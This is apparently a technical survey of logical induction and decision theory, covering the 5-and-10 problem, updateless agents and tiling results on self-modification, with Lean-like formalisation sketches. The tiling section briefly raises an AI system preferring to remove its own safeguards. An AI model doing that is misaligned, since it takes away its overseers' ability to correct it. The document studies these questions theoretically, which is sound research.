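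Exploration is risky because some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and explores on 0.1% of them will explore about once a day.

Garrabrant considers another cost more serious. An action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit, particularly when others try to predict the agent. Suppose the payoff is

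U_n = (A_n + 100·P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000,

so that the agent gains a little by taking the $10 and much more if the market expects it to take the $5. With 1% exploration, an agent that usually takes the $5 gets (5 + 99)/1000 = 0.104 on a normal day. When it explores and takes the $10, the market's prediction is still 99%, so it gets 0.109. The agent concludes that the $10 is better and makes a habit of it. The prediction then falls to 1%, and its usual payoff is 0.011, about a tenth of what it had before.

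This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1,000. It also affects the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If an agent plays against an imitator of about its own strength, the imitator fails to predict the agent's exploratory defections, which therefore earn a high payoff. So the agent learns to defect, and the imitator learns to expect this.

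Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose employer can read its source code. A single random theft might benefit the guard, since the employer couldn't have predicted it and might not think it worth punishing. But a guard that learned from this to steal regularly would never get the job.

### Facts an agent would do better to ignore

Even perfect predictions about untaken actions would leave Garrabrant's other obstacle. On day n a coin toss sets a bit b_n to 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit when it chooses. A far more powerful predictor, which uses its own inductor Q, does not. The payoff is

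U_n = (A_n + 100·b_n·Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

When the bit is 1, the agent therefore gets a large bonus if the predictor predicts that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. An agent that always takes the $10 gets 0.010 every day. An agent that takes the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1 gets 0.005 on half the days and 0.110 on the other half, averaging 0.0575 per day.

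The inductor-based agent nevertheless learns to take the $10 every time. When it sees that the bit is 0, it can't get the bonus, and the $10 is worth more. When the bit is 1, its choice doesn't affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. Before learning the bit, it would want to commit to the better policy, so there is reason to doubt that it would keep its own design.

People face the same problem when they keep secrets. In a card game described by Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing in that round. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that her card is high when she doesn't show it. She then loses $1 on every high card, which averages 50 cents per round. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability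 stays at one half and she loses only 25 cents per round.

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. A Bayesian agent can do this for ordinary observations by using its prior, the probabilities it started with, to choose a response to each possible observation. A logical inductor has no useful prior to go back to, because its first prices are nearly arbitrary and its later ones already reflect its traders' calculations.

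Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* illustrates this with a distant binary digit of π. Once traders have worked out the digit and bet on it, the inductor is nearly certain of its value, even though nobody has given it a new assumption. It can then no longer give a sensible answer to "what would you have believed if the digit had been 1?" Garrabrant had hoped that universal inductors would provide something like a prior, but concluded that they don't work for this.

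A compromise is to choose the policy for day n using the prices from an earlier day f(n). If f(n) is about log₂ n, the policy for day 1,000,000 comes from the prices on day 20. The agent then ignores everything it has calculated since day 20, including the hidden bit. But day-20 prices may be nonsense, and the agent could not use even day-1,000 prices until day 2^1,000. In the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Demski objected that a slower-growing f makes the agent more updateless but delays when it becomes any good, and nothing in the theory determines the right balance. *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts, develops another algorithm for making updateless decisions with limited computation.

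Benson-Tilsen asks instead for a "thin" logical prior, a computable set of beliefs that can be updated on the results of calculations, but only when those results are supplied explicitly. Computing the prior for longer would make its probabilities more precise without giving more weight to worlds in which the digit of π has its true value. The prior must also contain enough information about the consequences of policies to be useful for choosing one.

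These requirements conflict because working out a policy's consequences usually involves calculation. One could avoid the conflict by running an inductor briefly, freezing its beliefs and using them to decide all later computations. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "small" prior. The resulting agent would probably be stable, but one could say only that it does whatever looked best when its beliefs were frozen.

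Benson-Tilsen accepts that a thin prior could contain some mathematical facts from the start, since the conflict arises only when an agent learns new ones. The post leaves open whether the problem has a purely mathematical answer, because what counts as a reasonable counterfactual may depend partly on human judgement.

### What if a false mathematical statement were true?

A counterpossible question is about what would follow if something impossible were true. An agent is a program, so if the program outputs 5, the statement "the agent takes the $10" contradicts arithmetic. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) identified counterpossible reasoning, along with choosing whole policies instead of single actions, as a promising direction for decision theory.

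Conditional prices stop meaning much once the assumption has been refuted. Suppose Γ refutes ψ and the price of ψ has fallen to a millionth of a dollar. The conditional price of φ given ψ is then 20% if "φ and ψ" costs a fifth of that, and 90% if it costs nine tenths, yet the two markets differ by less than a millionth of a dollar. Once D has refuted ψ, neither ψ nor "φ and ψ" can pay anything, so a trader with a better opinion about the ratio cannot profit from it.

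If both prices reach exactly zero, the cap makes the conditional price 1 for every φ, so the market gives a probability of 100% to both φ and its negation. The ordinary formula would give 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant note that people can give odd answers to such questions without harm. Someone certain to take the $10 might say that they would have to be blind to take the $5, a strange prediction that still leads them to take the $10. A formal agent can make an equally strange prediction about taking the $10, which leads it to avoid the $10 and never learn that the prediction was wrong.

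*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) suggests that it may be a mistake to look for one correct answer to each such question. Probability theory made progress by treating people's starting beliefs as subjective and requiring only that they be consistent with each other, and a theory of counterfactuals might do the same. It would still need a requirement to rule out an agent that thinks the $10 is worthless.

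### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids questions about actions the agent doesn't take by leaving their rewards undefined. On each day t, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one, gives an estimate e_t of its reward, and then receives a reward r_t. Both numbers are between 0 and 1.

The agent learns from hypotheses, each of which recommends an option every day and promises a reward h_t for taking it. The agent rejects a hypothesis on any day when h_t > e_t. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

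- It does not overestimate. In the long run, the average of e_t − r_t is at most zero.
- It has a reason for its rejections. If it rejects a hypothesis on infinitely many days, there must be a set M of test days on which it took the recommended option, and the sum of r_t − h_t over the test days so far must tend to −∞ along the days on which it rejects the hypothesis.

These conditions solve the 5-and-10 problem. One hypothesis recommends the $10 every day and promises a reward of 1. Taking the $10 always yields that reward, so the hypothesis's record on any set of test days is exactly zero and can't tend to −∞. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and after the last rejection the agent's estimate must be 1 every day. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so the share of days on which it takes the $5 approaches zero.

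Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an efficient program can identify an option that always pays at least L_t when chosen, the agent's average reward is eventually at least the average of L_t. For example, in Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the agent learns to take only the opaque box. A similar theorem covers options with pseudorandom payoffs. If no sufficiently fast program can predict the binary digits of π, an agent choosing between a fixed reward x and a reward equal to a remote digit learns to choose the digit when x is below one half.

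Such an agent can be constructed by holding an auction among the hypotheses every day. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a daily allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) on day n for the ith hypothesis. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can always afford another test, but the total allowance for all hypotheses per day shrinks to zero.

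Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the $5 and promises 1. Whenever it wins at a bid of 1, it loses 0.5. Its allowance over the first 1,000 days is about 7.5, which covers about 15 such losses. The agent keeps testing it, but less and less often, so the average loss from exploring goes to zero.

The auction also takes much less computation than LIA. If every hypothesis runs in time of order g(t), the agent needs time of order g(t)·q(t), where q can grow extremely slowly. Except in trivial cases, order g(t) is not enough, because a hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

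Researchers who study repeated choices often aim to minimise regret, which compares the agent's reward with what another option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues argue against requiring this. Suppose an agent chooses option 1 with probability p, option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more. An agent that always chooses option 1 gets 3/4, but its regret is 1/4 because option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 has no regret but gets only 1/4.

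The theory doesn't make agents updateless. In the game with the hidden bit, suppose an agent followed the better policy and the predictor came to expect it. One hypothesis could promise 0.010 for taking the $10 when the bit is 0, and just under 0.110 for taking it when the bit is 1. Both promises would hold, so the agent's estimates would have to average almost 0.060. The agent's average reward would be 0.0575, so it would be overestimating.

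The theory also does not imply that the agent's beliefs are coherent in the way a logical inductor's are. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could imply this, and conjecture that an inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build one of their agents.

### Plugging agents into an environment

An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, keeps the logical inductor but gives it different questions. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), the agent works with a finite list of "embedders". An embedder is a function that takes any agent and returns the payoff that agent would get, possibly with some randomness. Each day the agent proceeds as follows:

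1. It discards every embedder whose expected payoff for the agent itself doesn't match what really happens.
2. For each remaining embedder, it asks the inductor how well it could do there by copying the best agent on a fixed list.
3. It picks the embedder that offers the highest payoff and acts as the best agent for that embedder would.

In Garrabrant's game with the market's prediction, a suitable embedder would compare two simple agents, "always take the $5" and "always take the $10". It would put each agent into both the choice and the prediction, and return about 0.105 for the first and 0.010 for the second. The inductor can check these values by calculation, so the agent takes the $5 without needing to explore.

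The optimism in the third step is dangerous if the list is infinite. For example, suppose a button always gives an electric shock, but for every number k the list contains an embedder in which the button shocks the agent k times and then gives a reward on every later press. After any number of shocks, there is still an embedder in which the next press gives a reward, so optimism can lead the agent to keep pressing.

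The original paper also claimed that the agent's method of choosing does at least as well as every agent on its list, but the later write-up gives a counterexample. Suppose a player wins 1 by making the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always playing left and always playing right both score 1, so the method mixes them half and half, and the two players match only half the time. The write-up offers a weaker conjecture, restricted to embedders in which the agent would not gain by optimising for some other environment. Its author had tried and failed to prove or disprove the conjecture, and suspected that it was false. Asymptotic decision theory also fails on problems like the one with the hidden bit.

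### Inductors playing against each other

Predictions about an agent most naturally come from other players. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers inductors that play the same game every day, each choosing the move with the highest expected payoff.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over everyone's moves such that no player, knowing only its own move, could gain by switching. For example, in the game of chicken, two drivers approach each other and each can go straight or swerve. If a traffic light tells one to go straight and the other to swerve, neither gains by disobeying. Classical learning methods also lead to such equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell prove this in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* for players who switch moves with probabilities proportional to their past regret.

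The argument for inductors relies on calibration. If we group the days by what a player's inductor expected the others to do, the others' actual moves within each group match those expectations in the long run. The player chose a best reply to those expectations. A move that is a best reply to several forecasts is also a best reply to their average, so each of the player's moves is a best reply to what the others did, on average, on the days when the player made it. If this is true of every player, the long-run frequencies form a correlated equilibrium.

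The proof assumes that, in the limit, a player's own move tells it nothing about the others' moves. This assumption fails when one inductor is much stronger. One example is a version of matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, but the second player also gets a small consolation prize when both coins show heads. If the second player is the weaker one, its opponent can predict everything it does except its rare exploration. The weaker player then does best to play heads nearly always and collect the prize, although in equilibrium both players would randomise at about even odds. The post doesn't prove the assumption for any interesting case, such as identical players, and a commenter asked whether anyone had.

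Two inductors might also settle on a convention for no good reason. In one sketched example of chicken, a rich trader in each inductor bets against swerving, one on even days and the other on odd days. Each player learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. Because going straight on those days would cause a crash, the pattern may persist after the traders have run out of money.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more permissive result. Two of their agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. Neither agent can average less than that guaranteed amount in the long run. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and a lone defector 1, the guaranteed amount is 1/3, so two agents can cooperate on nearly all days.

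The proof constructs the agents so that neither learns to exploit the other. Each estimates its reward at slightly more than 1/3. It does test hypotheses that promise more, but only on rare days when its opponent makes the most damaging reply. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 therefore gets only 1/3 whenever the agent tests it. The agents have to coordinate their test days. The theorem shows only that such a pair exists, so two agents built separately could just as well end up defecting.

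### Asking for learning guarantees instead

Kosoy objects to the way most of these problems are posed. In comments on Finnveden's post, Kosoy argued that one cannot first assume a model of the world and then ask how to choose, because a model is meaningful only together with a way of learning it. Kosoy would instead state what a learning agent should achieve over many rounds and look for algorithms that provably achieve it. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, for instance, an ordinary reinforcement learner learns to leave the second box because that pays more.

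Kosoy applied the incomplete models from *Forecasting using incomplete models* to a harder case. A blackmailer who can predict the agent sends a demand only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent will pay. Once a demand arrives, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, but it doesn't affect whether there are any. Suppose termites appear in 1% of rounds and cost $1 million. An incomplete model that describes only this frequency guarantees the agent an average loss of at most $10,000 a round if it never pays. Another model, in which paying means no termites, also fits the observations, but it doesn't predict when a demand will arrive, so it can't guarantee a loss below $1 million. The agent follows the model with the better guarantee and refuses to pay.

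In problems like the one with the hidden bit, however, no experience can teach an agent how a predictor responds to choices the agent would have made in other circumstances. Kosoy therefore doubts that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve them. If the agent can make binding commitments that the predictor sees, it can try them and observe the results. Demski worried that the agent might bind itself to something foolish before it had learned much, and Kosoy answered that the commitments should expire.

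Demski agreed that learning and decision-making belong together, but thought that an agent should also be able to learn from situations it has only reasoned about. Suppose an agent is about to face Newcomb's problem for the last time, against a predictor that is weaker than the agent but has its source code. Taking one box can't bring rewards in later rounds, so an agent that learns only from its own history takes both. The predictor can foresee this by studying smaller versions of the problem, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that had predictably taken one box would have been richer, and Demski wants a definition of regret that counts taking both boxes as a mistake.

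Kosoy replied that such predictors may not be a fair test. In the extreme case, the "predictor" is a single line of code that always defects, with a comment claiming it foresaw the agent's defection. Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a predictor that weak, and was willing to stop requiring agents to solve the purely logical versions of these problems, but still thought an agent could do better on the last round.

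## Whether an agent would keep its own design

An agent's design tiles if the agent keeps that design when given the chance to alter itself or build a successor. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a plane, because the design should repeat from one moment to the next. If an agent can foresee that its way of choosing will cost it money, as in the last round of Newcomb's problem, it has a reason to change how it chooses before the round begins, and its design then fails to tile.

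*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling in terms of trust. An agent trusts its later self if, when offered a given set of modifications to that self, it doesn't prefer to make any of them. A property tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones and the set includes modifications that would remove the property.

One reason to study this is that safeguards in an AI system are of little use if the system would rather remove them. Tiling is also a test of decision theories. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction is made, however, it would choose to become an agent that takes only one.

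### Agents that act only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the main obstacle for logical agents in 2013. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in its theory Γ that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, and if it could, it would hardly need a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" is that a tiling result must allow for this ignorance. The agent therefore needs a general argument:

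1. The successor will do b only if it has found a proof in Γ that b is safe.
2. So if the successor does b, Γ proves "b is safe".
3. What Γ proves is true, so b is safe.

The agent can establish the first two steps by reading the successor's program. The third requires Γ to prove □Q → Q, where Q is "b is safe". By Löb's theorem, Γ can do this only if it already proves Q, so the agent itself would have to prove that each of the successor's actions is safe.

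The proof of Löb's theorem shows why this kind of trust is so costly. Suppose Γ does prove □Q → Q. Gödel's methods provide a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then Q". Γ can then reason as follows:

- Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then Q" is also provable, because it is equivalent to L.
- "L is provable" is provable too, because Γ can check the proof of L.
- It follows that Q is provable, so by □Q → Q, Q is true.

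Γ has now proved that if L is provable, then Q. That statement is L, so Γ has proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and Q follows. The argument uses no facts about b, so it would also "prove" a dangerous action safe.

The agent can get around this by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let Γ_1 be Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, let Γ_2 add the same assumption about Γ_1, and so on. An agent that uses Γ_3 can approve a successor that uses Γ_2. That successor can approve one that uses Γ_1, which can approve one that uses Peano arithmetic. The agent that uses Peano arithmetic can't approve a successor this way, so the chain ends after three successors.

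In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor revives an old idea for avoiding the third step. The agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly. Payor gets basic tiling to work in a simple problem but expects the method to be brittle.

### What changes with probabilities

As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A probabilistic version of the theorem would replace "Q is provable" with "my probability for Q is at least 90%". Suppose a reasoner can prove that it gives "0≠1" a probability of at least 99%, and that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that it gives "0=1" at most 1%. It can therefore prove the sentence "if my probability for 0=1 is at least 90%, then 0=1", because the condition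 is provably false. If the probabilistic version held, the reasoner could then prove that 0=1.

Peano arithmetic has no such argument, because it cannot prove that "0=1" is unprovable. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails for probabilities. Its second step would require a reasoner that gives L a probability of at least 90% to be almost certain that it does so. The proof needs the same threshold in both places, but with a small margin of error, like the one in the introspection theorem, the reasoner can be almost certain only that its probability is above, say, 89.99%.

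This removes an argument against self-trust but doesn't show that any agent will keep its design. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to the reasoner that expects to compute whether φ is true and then believe the opposite, but that reasoner has a good reason to rewrite itself. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* also notes a drawback of avoiding Löb's theorem. Some proof-based agents use the theorem to cooperate with each other, and their arguments don't carry over directly to probabilities.

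In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky commented on an early, uncomputable theory of probabilistic self-reference. He wanted a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it before calling the obstacle resolved. Logical induction later provided a computable reasoner that trusts its future beliefs, but not the worked example.

### Tiling results for updateless agents

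Demski and colleagues prove four tiling theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. In their setting, a policy assigns an action to every possible observation, and observations include memories. Some actions modify the policy by forcing particular responses to particular observations. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but does not change the policy. For example, if the action is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart is the robot pretending to do so.

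A policy's effective behaviour is what remains after replacing every self-modifying action with its twin, writing the forced responses into the policy, and repeating until no modifications are left. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends with a single answer.

The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and calculate expected utility from their prior. A version called UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses the best. The theorem for this version assumes the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. For example, a fair environment may give an agent less utility for walking east, but not for being written in C++.

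The proof takes one line. Any self-modifying policy has the same effective behaviour as some policy without modifications, so the two have the same expected utility and the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying one. The agent may still be indifferent between them, and the theorem doesn't determine which it then chooses.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision. It never has to trust a later choice that it can't predict, and no realistic agent could work out its response to every possible observation in advance.

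UDT 1.0, Dai's earlier version, still uses the prior but chooses a response to one observation at a time, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, learns that it is in the second round and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that its other choice is green, and treats the two choices as independent, pressing green is worth $2 and pressing red $4. An action that pressed green and also forced the second choice to be green would be worth $10, so the agent would want to modify itself.

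One theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers the action alone. Together with fairness, this assumption implies that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But Demski and colleagues object that the agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, not from reasoning about how it makes them.

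Their main theorem tries to supply that reasoning. Let V(a) be the agent's expected utility given that it does a now, and V(a, b) its expected utility given that it also does b on some other occasion, called "later" here. Let m be a self-modifying action that forces the later response c, and let m′ be its twin. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the forced response is not itself a modification.
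- The environment is fair to single actions, so V(m) = V(m′, c).
- The agent has faith in its own maximising. If it assumes that it will later do its part of the best pair of actions, whatever that is, it expects at least the value of the best pair.
- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it will later do whatever looks best on its own.

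The proof is a chain of comparisons, in which a ranges over actions that don't modify the agent:

1. V(m) = V(m′, c), by fairness.
2. This is at most the value of the best pair (a, b), because m′ and c are one such pair.
3. That is at most the value of the best a, given that the agent later does its part of the best pair, by faith in its own maximising.
4. That equals the value of the best a, given that the agent later does whatever looks best on its own, by the fourth assumption.
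5. That equals the highest V(a), because the agent already knows that it will do whatever looks best.

Some ordinary action is therefore at least as good as m. In the button game, the fourth step fails because red looks better on its own, even though the best pair is green and green.

The agent in this theorem must know how good the result of its later actions will be, but not what those actions will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also call the limits on self-modification severe, and expect a better proof could relax them but not remove them for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

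A variant in the paper's appendix assumes that the agent never expects knowledge of its choice in one situation to change which choice is best in another, so its faith only has to cover single choices rather than pairs of choices. Under these assumptions, the agent does at least as well by pretending to modify itself as by actually doing it.

### Replacing exact probabilities with a logical inductor

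The agents in these theorems know their expected utilities exactly, including expectations about their own expectations. Demski and colleagues would like to replace this exact knowledge with a logical inductor's estimates. They ask when an updateless agent should use what it has learned, because the inductor's early prices make a terrible prior.

The example is a version of counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid after heads. With a fair coin, a policy of paying earns $45 on average.

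Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some demonstration tosses first. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to use them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the tosses and always pay. A good updateless agent therefore uses evidence unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, but they don't know which conditions on a logical inductor would achieve this.

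It is unclear what such an agent observes. Its beliefs change because it has been thinking, so Demski and colleagues propose treating its complete list of prices as the observation. But a sentence stating tomorrow's whole price list is much longer than any sentence the inductor prices today.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" adds prices for these very long sentences. Each day, the price of φ must equal the average of its possible prices the next day, weighted by the probability of each possible price list. For example, if φ costs 50 cents today, it might cost 30 or 70 cents tomorrow with equal probability. Learning the next day's list is then an ordinary Bayesian update.

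This requirement is still too weak. An inductor could meet it by being certain that prices will never change, and it would then have given probability zero to every change that occurs. An updateless agent also needs sensible prices for statements such as "if I respond to this price list with that action, the result will be good". Demski and colleagues conjecture that further consistency conditions would make a version of UDT 1.0 possible, but they have no tiling theorem for it.

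### From trusting beliefs to keeping a design

The self-trust theorem falls short of what a tiling proof needs because it allows an error that shrinks to zero without any deadline. Suppose that on some day an agent values keeping its program at 0.700 and a rewrite at 0.705, when the right values are the other way round. No theorem about logical inductors rules out an error of 0.005 on that day. The mistake would hardly matter over an endless series of forecasts, but a rewrite may be irreversible, and the original market may not be running afterwards to correct the mistake.

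The theorem also covers sequences of sentences, one for each day, but an agent deciding whether to install a program tonight faces a single question. A logical inductor's prices for tonight can be nonsense, and it will still be a logical inductor.

An agent can also trust its later self's beliefs without approving of its later self's actions. For example, it might expect its later self to estimate a quantity U perfectly and then try to minimise U. A tiling proof therefore has to show that the later agent will have acceptable goals and will act on its estimates.

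Finally, an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself must compare two futures, only one of which will happen. Bets on a rewrite that never happens are void, so the agent may never learn what the rewrite was worth, just as the agent in the 5-and-10 problem may never learn to value the $10. The self-trust theorem doesn't rule out this failure, since it applies to the 5-and-10 agent's beliefs too. In the game with the hidden bit, an agent could correctly trust all its later beliefs and still want to bind its later self to a different policy.

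### Attempts to join the two

A restricted tiling result from 2018 uses a logical inductor. The agent chooses 0 or 1 every day, its utility is a known continuous formula in the infinite sequence of its choices, and traders can look up its past choices. In the limit, the agent expects to do at least as well by making its next few choices itself as by handing them to any fixed efficient program. The comparison rescales utility so that later choices don't automatically become negligible.

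The proof works one step at a time. The agent picks whichever action it values more today, so it estimates that its own choice is at least as good as the program's. Today's estimate also agrees in the limit with the expected value of tomorrow's estimate, and tomorrow's agent will again prefer its own choice. Repeating the argument covers any fixed number of days. The proof requires that the value of "whatever I do" match the value of the action the agent actually takes, even if something else chose its last few actions, and that the match improve at a known rate.

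The number of days can't grow with time, because every step adds an error. For example, an agent might think it worthwhile to swim to a distant island but stay ashore because it isn't quite sure it would keep swimming at every stage. The result also excludes programs that respond to the inductor's prices, so it has little bearing on successors as capable as the agent. The agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because it evaluates an action by putting it into a fixed formula.

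Later in 2018 Diffractor tried a different argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. If an agent can calculate the good move another program would make next, it can make that move itself and keep its own way of choosing, so it has no need to become the other program. Diffractor's example is an environment that rewards a "hamster dance". An agent that doesn't quite remember the steps may prefer to turn into a program that does, but not if it can look up that program's next step.

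The argument needs a fair environment and again assumes that the value of "I take an action" matches the value of the action taken. It also assumes that the agent trusts its next estimate even when it supposes it will take a particular action. Diffractor called this last assumption false in general but plausible if the next version of the agent knows for certain whether it takes that action. After a commenter challenged the assumption, a reply apparently by Diffractor expressed less confidence in it.

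An expected-utility maximiser will go on producing expected-utility maximisers forever if all the assumptions hold exactly and it settles ties in favour of its own design. Logical inductors satisfy the assumed equalities only in the limit, if at all. The proof also requires the agent to always take the action it values most, which an agent that sometimes explores doesn't do. But without exploration, the agent's estimates for actions it doesn't take may become meaningless.

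*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, written no earlier than September 2025, starts from the main theorem of Demski and colleagues. That theorem assumes the agent knows how good its later choice will be, and the paper weakens this assumption to allow an error of ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so the agent never prefers a modification by more than ε.

The manuscript then argues that an agent can learn to make the error small. It combines Eisenstat's version of logical induction with the bidding agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, and assumes that the agent faces the same choices repeatedly. For any available modification, let ρ_t be the amount by which the agent prefers it on day t, or zero if it doesn't. The main conclusion is that

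(ρ_1 + … + ρ_T)/T → 0 as T → ∞.

This is a long-run average, so it doesn't guarantee a good decision on any particular day. If ρ_t were 0.5 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero otherwise, the average after 1,000 days would be only 0.002. But the agent would still want to modify itself on infinitely many days, and a single irreversible change could end the series.

One version of the result assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. A second version drops this assumption but requires the agent to try every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The agent doesn't have to modify itself. By the fairness assumption, a modification is worth the same as its twin combined with the response that the modification would force, so the agent can try those two actions instead. Trying ordinary actions avoids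 irreversible rewrites but not the other dangers of exploration, and it doesn't help an agent that makes the decision only once.

The manuscript still lets a modification change only one response, and its proof relies on the agent and its modified version having the same prices. It leaves open what happens if a successor runs its own inductor, since the agent would then have to judge choices the successor made using prices that may differ from the agent's.

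## Machine-checking the criterion and the existence theorem

Many of the arguments about decisions and self-modification are only sketches, and later readers found mistakes in some of them. A proof assistant would catch an invalid step, but somebody must first define markets, traders and exploitation in its language. A natural place to start is the theorem that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, because its proof is complete and relies on little outside mathematics. Nobody seems to have published a formalisation of it in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, although an unannounced attempt could exist. Flint's Python program runs the construction without proving any of its properties.

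The existence theorem has two versions that differ a lot in difficulty. In version A, for any countable list of traders and any growing list of sentences, there are prices that none of the traders exploits. Version B, which Garrabrant and colleagues proved, concerns efficient traders and adds that a program can compute the prices.

### Version A: suitable prices exist

In Lean-like notation, version A needs only these definitions:

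```
inductive Sentence (α : Type)             -- α: the prime sentences
  | prime : α → Sentence α
  | not   : Sentence α → Sentence α
  | and   : Sentence α → Sentence α → Sentence α

def World (α)  := α → Bool                -- true or false for each prime
def truth      : World α → Sentence α → ℝ -- 1 or 0, by the truth tables
def Prices (α) := ℕ → Sentence α → [0,1]  -- a day, then a sentence

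structure Order (α) (n : ℕ) where
  traded     : Finset (Sentence α)
  shares     : Sentence α → Prices α → ℝ
  continuous : ∀ φ, Continuous (shares φ)
  no_future  : shares depends only on prices up to day n

def Trader (α) := (n : ℕ) → Order α n

def worth T P W n :=
  ∑ i ≤ n, ∑ φ ∈ (T i).traded,
    (T i).shares φ P * (truth W φ - P i φ)

def plausible D n := {W | ∀ φ ∈ D n, truth W φ = 1}
def worths T P D  := {x | ∃ n, ∃ W ∈ plausible D n, x = worth T P W n}

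def Exploits T P D :=
  BddBelow (worths T P D) ∧ ¬ BddAbove (worths T P D)

theorem version_A (D : ℕ → Set (Sentence α)) (hD : Monotone D)
    (T : ℕ → Trader α) :
    ∃ P : Prices α, ∀ k, ¬ Exploits (T k) P D
```

A world here assigns truth values only to the prime sentences, and `truth` extends them to all other sentences, so the truth values in every world follow the truth tables. A share of φ bought at price p is worth the truth value of φ minus p, so `worth` needs no separate cash term. `BddBelow` and `BddAbove` mean "bounded below" and "bounded above".

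None of these definitions involves programs. Because there are only countably many programs, the list T can contain every computable trader, including all the efficient ones. No computable market over Peano arithmetic can withstand every computable trader, so the prices in version A may be uncomputable. Version A therefore covers more traders than the published theorem but gives less information about the prices.

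The proof uses the same three steps as LIA (MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm), but the first and third are easier. Prices can be irrational, so the market can use an exact fixed point each day, and the combined trader never gains in any world. TradingFirm needs a bound on each trader's possible losses to exist, but doesn't have to compute it. The bound exists because a continuous function on a closed cube has a maximum.

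The rest of the proof needs only finite truth tables, basic facts about continuous functions, Brouwer's theorem and the finite sum of the weighted budgets. It uses Lean's axiom of choice to pick one fixed point for each day, given the prices chosen for earlier days.

The proof does not use probability measures. Only the Budgeter part uses the assumption that D grows. This assumption ensures that a world plausible today was also plausible on every earlier day, so the earlier budget checks covered it. The sets D_n don't have to be finite, since an order depends on only finitely many truth values.

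### Version B: a program computes them

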